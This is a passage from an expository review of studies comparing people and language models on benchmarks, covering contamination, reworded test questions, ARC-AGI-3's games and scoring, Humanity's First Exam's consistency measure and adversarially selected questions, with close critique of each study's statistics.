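The exceptions suggest that contamination is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large drop. Math-Shepherd, which was trained with rewards for correct steps in mathematics, lost 7.2 points although it gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but the models' scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also fit a model to a test indirectly, by collecting similar training problems or by keeping whichever version scores best.

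Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell from 56.6% to 50.4% on GSM1k, whose questions it could not have seen.

### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers and rules that kept the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models.

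Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the altered ones. Changing only names had little effect, and changing numbers had more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also argued that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, used the paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues as a case study and argued that its significance test was wrong for comparing two datasets. The original score comes from only 100 problems, too few to measure a small drop reliably. In a revised version, they kept their test but conceded that the drops are not statistically significant under the blog post's assumptions.

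Most of the models could have dropped together by chance, because they all answered the same 100 original problems, and the numbers in those problems may have happened to be slightly easier. Three-digit answers were somewhat more common in the altered problems. Larger numbers are probably not the whole explanation, since the two models whose arithmetic the team checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

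Several models took both this test and GSM1k, so their results can be compared:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | 100 GSM8K problems | Same problems, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 41.4 |

GPT-4o's score barely dropped in any of the tests, while the scores of the two Phi models clearly dropped. The results for Llama 3 8B differed between tests. A model that had memorized particular answers should have failed when the numbers changed, and Llama 3 8B did not. It may have learned GSM8K's kinds of problem well enough to handle new numbers but not new situations, or the difference may come from the prompts.

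The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant detail. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the text mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Two models subtracted those five from the total. On problems of this type, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 77.4%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, but they wrote that they would not expect a pupil who understood the mathematics to vary as the models did. Some pupils would probably subtract the kiwis too, because nearly every number in a school problem matters. Another problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A careful reader could wonder whether to count only the food that remains. Jia and Liang found in 2017 that adding one sentence to a reading comprehension passage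 lowered people's F1 scores by 3.4 points, so people's scores would probably drop somewhat on these problems too.

### Paraphrasing whole benchmarks

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, leaving the answer options unchanged. The questions came from six benchmarks, including RACE and MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. The researchers then tested 34 models, mostly from 2024.

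Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 scored lower, five stayed about the same and one improved. Accuracy averaged roughly 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of questions.

The order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was negative, probably because some of them always chose the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent but inaccurate. Six models had almost identical scores of about 24%, as they would if each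 of them did this.

The main weakness is the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks to future work. They argued that the paraphrases were sound because models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, but adding paraphrases can never lower that count, even if they change the meaning. They also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". HellaSwag's questions are unfinished texts, so the model could have added an ending that conflicts with the correct option.

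Older benchmarks also tended to have more models whose scores dropped, as one would expect from contamination, but with only six benchmarks and a correlation of −0.33, the trend was not statistically significant.

### Indirect wording and six models

In March 2026, Reddy M and Karmakar combined three tests of MMLU on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B. They call these frontier models, but most were already more than a year old.

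They first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They flagged 71 questions (13.8%) because the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The figures for single subjects mean little because each is based on only nine questions. Philosophy's 66.7%, for example, is six questions. A model may also not have trained on the pages the search found, or may have trained on pages it missed.

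The paper estimates that contamination raised accuracy by about four points. This was not a measured difference between flagged and unflagged questions. Reddy M and Karmakar multiplied accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed 0.4:

$$0.74 \times 0.138 \times 0.4 \approx 0.04$$

For the second test, GPT-4o rewrote about 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. One version was a paraphrase, and the other referred indirectly to the main people or things in the question. Accuracy averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions compared with the originals, while GPT-4o gained 0.6.

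There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points, not 7.0, and the two results differ only in the original scores. All the accuracies for individual models correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, except the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This suggests that those two scores came from a different set of questions. If so, GPT-4o's apparent stability is meaningless. The paper also reports no human check that the new versions kept their meaning. An indirect reference adds a step for any reader, who has to work out what it refers to.

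DeepSeek-R1 was a strong reasoning model, but it scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the third test, models had to fill in a missing word from a question or a missing wrong answer option. DeepSeek-R1 never gave an exact match, but its output overlapped substantially with the missing option 76.6% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to a special kind of memory that stores ideas without exact words. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program compared the reference with DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning, which would never match exactly but would often contain many of the right words.

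The third test flagged 72.5% of questions on average, which the paper presents as strong evidence of memorisation. The paper compares how often the models restored a missing word with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which assumes random guessing from the whole vocabulary. But English speakers can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The models also exactly reconstructed a wrong option 14.2% of the time, which is better evidence, though some wrong options are also easy to guess.

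### Typos, extra characters and paraphrases

*Brittlebench*, a Meta study by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (March 2026, revised October), tested newer models on altered versions of eight benchmarks. These were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open models. The first two date from 2025 and are no longer their developers' best.

The table shows drops in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Added text includes personas and emotional phrases.

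| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Each figure is the drop from the most damaging alteration of its type on each benchmark, so a typical alteration lowers scores less. On MMLU, for example, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about two points. The typos were also heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of getting them. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. When Claude Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, its average drop across three of the worst word-level changes shrank only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

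Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of its prompt. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how often answers to the same question change between versions. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in every version and another in half of them. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance within questions averages (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125, so two-thirds of the total comes from wording.

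Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the team ran each version only once and so could not separate the effect of wording from random changes between runs.

They also report that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The 2025 paraphrase study found stable rankings, but it measured them with Kendall's τ across 34 models whose accuracy ranges from 24% to 87%. A swap between two models with nearly equal scores barely affects that measure, but it counts as a changed ranking among the six models.

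The checks on meaning were better than in the other rewording studies. Three experts judged samples of the four riskiest alterations, and GPT-5 judged 2,400 more and found five that had lost information needed for the answer. People also rated samples of the paraphrases, nearly always highly. But someone who judges a question with typos to be answerable might still misread a word when answering it under test conditions.

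### From a lower score to memorisation

A model's score can fall on new or altered questions because it had memorized the old ones, because the new ones are harder for everyone, because that model handles the change badly, or by chance. Larger samples reduce the role of chance. Testing people on both versions would show how much harder the new questions are, provided no one sees both versions of the same question.

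| Study | Change to the questions | Check on the new versions | Did people answer both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | New problems | Independent solvers | Yes, 14 people |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | New names, numbers and details | Ten examples per template read by hand | No |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Machine paraphrases | No manual check | No |
| Reddy M and Karmakar | Paraphrases and indirect wording | None reported | No |
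| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, padding, added text, paraphrases | Experts judged samples | No |

A further control would be to reword questions written after a model's training had ended. The model would never have seen these questions, so a drop in its score could come from a general difficulty with rewording but not from memory. None of these studies included this control, so their rewording results cannot show how much of a drop comes from memory.

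The best evidence for overfitting to known questions therefore comes from GSM1k, where several smaller models did worse on new problems that people found no harder. The same study is also good evidence that the best models of 2024 could solve grade-school problems they had not seen. Paraphrasing replaces a question's wording, yet it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, far less than typos and other word-level damage did. This is evidence against reliance on remembered wording. No paraphrase test can rule out that the model remembers a question's content and recognises it in new words.

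None of the five studies in the table used the shifted SQuAD test sets from 2020, so they do not show whether newer models still fall behind people on Reddit posts and product reviews. Lunardi and colleagues included RACE, one of the held-out datasets in the 2019 competition, and their best model answered 74% of its questions correctly. But they used multiple choice, while the competition required answers copied from the passage, so the scores are not comparable.

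The 2020 sets would no longer be a clean test of current models either, because other researchers were using them by 2022 and copies may be in the models' training data. Researchers could write new passages and questions under SQuAD's instructions and give them to current models and to people with equal practice. They could also design entirely new tasks, as researchers did in 2026 to compare untrained people with frontier models.

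## 2026: Untrained people and frontier models on tasks made to be new

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence for AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that come without rules or stated goals. It gives the most direct comparison so far between untrained people and models on unfamiliar tasks. However, the games are interactive puzzles with no questions or text to read, so the results are not evidence about reading comprehension.

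### Games without instructions

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has at least six levels. Random play can occasionally complete the first level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

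The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied on ideas they expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, and that some things pursue goals. They treated two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. The private games' mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones.

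These precautions came from experience with the foundation's two earlier tests, in which the player works out a rule from a few pairs of grids. Those tests also had private puzzles, but a developer can train a model on millions of similar program-generated puzzles. The foundation found a sign that at least one model had trained on ARC puzzles. The foundation's prompt gave the cells as numbers and did not mention ARC, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

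### What a human score of 100% means

The foundation's main human result is that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that every game had some participants who solved it. Each person attempted about nine games, so nobody tried them all.

Nearly 500 members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco, and about ten of them tried each candidate game. A game could enter the collection only if at least two people finished every level on their first attempt. Designers reworked the games that fell short, so the figure of 100% follows from the rule for inclusion. If each person has a probability *p* of solving a game, the chance that at least two out of ten solve it is

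$$1 - (1-p)^{10} - 10\,p\,(1-p)^{9}$$

For *p* = 0.2, this is 0.62. A game that four people in five fail would therefore get in more often than not.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 342 attempts. People finished every level in 145 of these attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. The success rate on the private games is probably lower, because ARC Prize deliberately made the public ones easier.

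Many of the unsuccessful players came close. On the nine-level game that two of 14 people solved, at least eight of the other 12 finished six or more levels. Some people may also have given up early. Players could spend about 20 minutes on a game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Players received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and only $5 more for each game they solved, so more of them might have persisted with a larger bonus.

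Participants played no practice games, whereas the researchers in the 2020 SQuAD study had practised. The participants and the models received the same prompt, which stated only that they were playing a game and should try to win.

### Scoring by the number of actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on how far it gets. For each level, the foundation takes the people who completed it and finds their median number of actions, *h*. If the model needs *a* actions, its score for level *l* is

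$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the median. Suppose the median is 10. A model that takes 20 actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. The foundation stops a model that reaches five times the median, so a slower solution gets nothing.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with *n* levels of which the model completes the first *k*, the score is

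$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + k \cdot S_k}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The first term prevents a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The overall score is the average over all games.

On this scale, most people would score well below 100%. Someone who completed the first two levels of a six-level game at the median pace and then got stuck would score (1 + 2)/21, or 14%. The median includes only people who completed the level, so on hard levels it describes the stronger players. A model has to do about as well as a typical successful player on every level of every game to score 100%.

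ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best player on each level. It says it switched to the median player because a lucky early choice could let one person finish in fewer actions than any amount of reasoning would allow. The change made the standard somewhat easier to meet.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

When the test came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. A model that matched people on the first level of a six-level game and then got stuck would score 4.8%, so these models were mostly failing even the introductory levels or wasting many actions on them.

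By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved most of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's percentage scores on 55 private games for different amounts of reasoning and two ways of running it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
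| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own features also preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and condense the record when it gets long. At high effort, these features raised the score by 45 points on the same games. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, and most of its losses in the standard set-up came from lacking a continuous memory.

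The standard set-up gives every company's model the same interface and allows the closest comparison with March, when the best score was 0.5%. The memory features seem fairer for a comparison with people, because people remember what they were just thinking without writing it down. Participants had no notepad or programming tools, so ARC Prize treats a further test, in which Astra could write and run its own code, separately.

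With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, averaging 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games, because it thought models would have to explore more. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while participants cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

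The March result also depended partly on the set-up. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself on a version of one public game, and 97.1% with software from a Duke University team that helped it manage its record of past moves. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the software. The team had developed the software on three other games, and it did not reliably help on new ones.

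*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results, from December. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with its provider's features, and the Tufa Labs team won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The competition result is weaker evidence of how well systems handle unfamiliar tasks, because entrants build their systems for these games and can use the public ones in development. It still shows fast progress, since the same team won a 2025 preview competition with 12.58%.

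### Whether the games were still new

By September, developers had had six months to study the public games and could also have trained a model on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize aims to test general models that nobody has specially prepared, but it does not report whether Astra's training included games of this type.

Such training could teach a model what to expect from the format, such as a first level that introduces the controls, but not the particular rules of the private games. Astra still had to discover those rules by playing, and it usually did so in fewer moves than people. The result therefore shows that Astra adapted to new rules, whatever it had practised on before.

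ARC-AGI-3, like the 2020 comparison on Amazon reviews, does not show how people and models would compare after equal experience. Counting actions measures a player's experience within one game but leaves out earlier experience, such as the video games that many participants had probably played.

The tasks are also more clearly defined than most unfamiliar situations outside a test. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that solving them amounts to general intelligence.

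### Easy questions and a higher standard

Other tests use questions that most people find easy. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, none of which require specialist knowledge. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench website used to say that they beat every model, the best of which was Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that claim is now crossed out.

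The 1.8-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference. If individual scores typically varied by ten points around the average, the average of nine people would have a margin of error of nearly eight points, so the lead could easily disappear with nine different people.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a test of consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humanity's First Exam* that models can solve very hard problems but still sometimes fail at tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. Their test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variations with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 of the families include images and 57 are text only.

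The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on the main measure, family pass⁴. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, so one wrong answer in 16 means no credit (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

A model can do badly on such a measure without having any particular weakness. If it answers each prompt correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it passes a family with probability *p*¹⁶:

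| Correct on a single attempt | Families passed if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 98% | 72% |

The best models scored much higher than they would have if their errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, which would give a score of 70% with independent errors, but it scored 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. Faisal reports that each model answered each prompt six times, so Astra gave 3,264 answers, about 72 of them wrong. A score of 92.4% means it failed about ten families. If all 72 errors were in those ten, it got about seven of the 24 answers in each family wrong.

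The models were perfectly reliable on most families and right only some of the time on a few, so the drop from about 97% to 85.8% does not show that small changes in a prompt often make these models fail. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

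Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on this test with a single attempt, below the five best models. That score is not comparable with the models' 85.8%, which requires 16 correct answers to the same question. If people's errors were independent, 90.8% would become 21% on the stricter measure. Their errors, like the models', are probably concentrated on certain questions, so their real score would be higher, but it would be hard to measure because people remember a question they have just answered.

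### Questions kept because a model got them wrong

How researchers choose the questions can determine whether people or models score higher. Suppose a person and a model each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If researchers keep only the 100 questions the model missed, the model will score zero and the person will score about 90%.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) produced questions of this kind on purpose. Crowd workers wrote questions about SQuAD's Wikipedia passages and marked the answers, and a model immediately tried to answer each one. If the model's answer had an F1 above 40 against the worker's, the worker had to try again. They kept only the questions on which the model scored 40 or below. They did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT), and collected 12,000 questions against each.

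They then trained new copies of the three models on SQuAD and tested them on all the new sets. The table gives F1 scores.

| Questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 70.1 | 86.9 | 86.3 | – |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 21.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| Written to beat BERT | 17.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 76.9 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 16.8 | 28.9 | 26.7 | 73.7 |

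BERT and RoBERTa did about equally well on SQuAD. RoBERTa was 7.6 points ahead on the questions written to beat BERT, but slightly behind on those written to beat RoBERTa. So each model's score depended partly on whether the questions had been written to beat that kind of model.

The exact-match scores isolate the effect of selection. The copy of BERT that the workers tested their questions on scored zero on the test set because only questions it had answered wrongly were included. When Bartolo and colleagues trained the same network again on the same data, changing only the random starting point and order of examples, it scored 18.9. The new copy was no better at reading, but some of the original copy's errors were accidents of training, and the test set had been selected to include questions that produced them.

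Both people and all the models did worse on questions that workers had written against stronger models, so the added difficulty was not all accidental. The questions also shared fewer phrases with the passage, and more of them required comparisons or background knowledge. Training on them improved performance on other datasets too. BERT trained on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF reached an F1 of 69.8 on part of Natural Questions, compared with 68.2 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. On part of DROP, it scored 50.6 instead of 28.9, although DROP's makers had also used BiDAF to reject easy questions.

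The way questions were selected raised the human scores. Three people other than the writer tried each test question, and Bartolo and colleagues discarded it if none of the three matched the writer's answer. This removed between 12% and 17% of questions, depending on the set. Some of those questions had faulty answers, but others may have been valid but too hard for the people who tried them.

Humanity's First Exam uses milder versions of both filters. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter lets in many prompts that models usually answer correctly. If all five models answered a prompt correctly 97% of the time, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts. The five models were available in May and June 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the filter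 did not select directly against the newer models that scored highest.

Each original prompt needed correct answers from at least three of four raters, so the raters' 90.8% is partly a result of the selection. The researchers also required that a model's failure on the prompt would seem absurd. These criteria make sense for finding model weaknesses that matter to users, but they make the test unsuitable for estimating whether people or models are more reliable on easy questions in general, because nobody looked for questions that models always answer correctly and people sometimes get wrong.

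ARC-AGI-3 also selects for human success by requiring that two people solve each game, with no matching requirement for models. This selection favoured people, which makes it more impressive that Astra still used fewer actions.

### The same kind of test for people

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people reason consistently when an irrelevant detail of a question changes. They wrote 433 short prompts about everyday situations, each with two possible answers. In one, Chicago is north of a person called Ali, who then turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Another replaces Chicago with a painting. The answer to both is north, because turning around does not change Ali's location.

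Studdiford and Lupyan analyzed answers from 142 people recruited online, after excluding those who failed attention checks or answered too fast. Participants averaged 71% correct, against 50% for guessing. They did better on compass questions about distant places (64%) than about nearby objects (58%). They also tended to expect an effect where there was none. They were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state, such as pouring water into a cup, but 79% of the time when it did not.

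Many of the 46 language models in the study made the same mistakes. Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, tended to score lower on the same categories as people did (correlation 0.89). The strongest models made fewer errors than people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and neither is among the leading models at the end of 2026.

The largest inconsistency was between people's answers to two versions of a question about a stove. When people read that coffee is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove, 79% chose "colder" as what happens to the coffee. When the question mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder". Inattention cannot explain this difference, because people who guessed would be right half the time.

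It may not be an error of reasoning, though. People usually mention things because they are relevant, so a reader could reasonably assume that someone who turns on the stove means to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their prompts are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked for the more likely answer instead of the only possible one. So some of the 29% that people got wrong reflects disagreement about what the prompt implies. This explanation is less convincing for the compass questions, because no plausible assumption would put the painting to Ali's south.

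Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group some questions twice to test whether the errors were stable. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and many people defended their wrong answers in writing. The researchers also estimate that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer 3.84 times as likely. That figure is hard to interpret because, according to the methods section, they repeated only the questions that people had got wrong, which would leave no correct first answers for comparison.

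To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers sorted attention heads, components that pass information between words, by whether they responded more to a prompt's subject matter or to its abstract structure. Switching off the heads that responded more to subject matter made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the others had a smaller effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on matching patterns. The experimental evidence for this comes only from the models, and the conclusion about people is inferred from similar behaviour, which different mechanisms could also produce.

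Earlier experiments found that people often fail to carry a rule from one setting to another. Studdiford and Lupyan cite work by Peter Wason from 1968 and later studies of logical rules. In one version of Wason's task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, but many people turn over the 4 instead of the 7. People can find the same logic much easier in a familiar setting, such as checking whether anyone drinking beer is under age.

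Studdiford and Lupyan also cite a 1985 study by Kotovsky and colleagues, part of a line of research showing that someone who can solve one version of a puzzle may fail at another with the same structure. People also sometimes fail to apply rules they know. In a 2013 study by Lupyan, people who could correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones still sometimes mistook 798 for an odd number. Many who got it right still considered it "less even" than 400.

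People who fail these problems may still know the abstract rule. Someone who has put the painting in the wrong place can usually see the mistake after stopping to think, and diagrams or written calculation help with formal problems. But Studdiford and Lupyan know of no evidence that training people in formal methods improves their everyday reasoning on problems like these. Models may also benefit from reasoning at length, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the prompts that people found harder.
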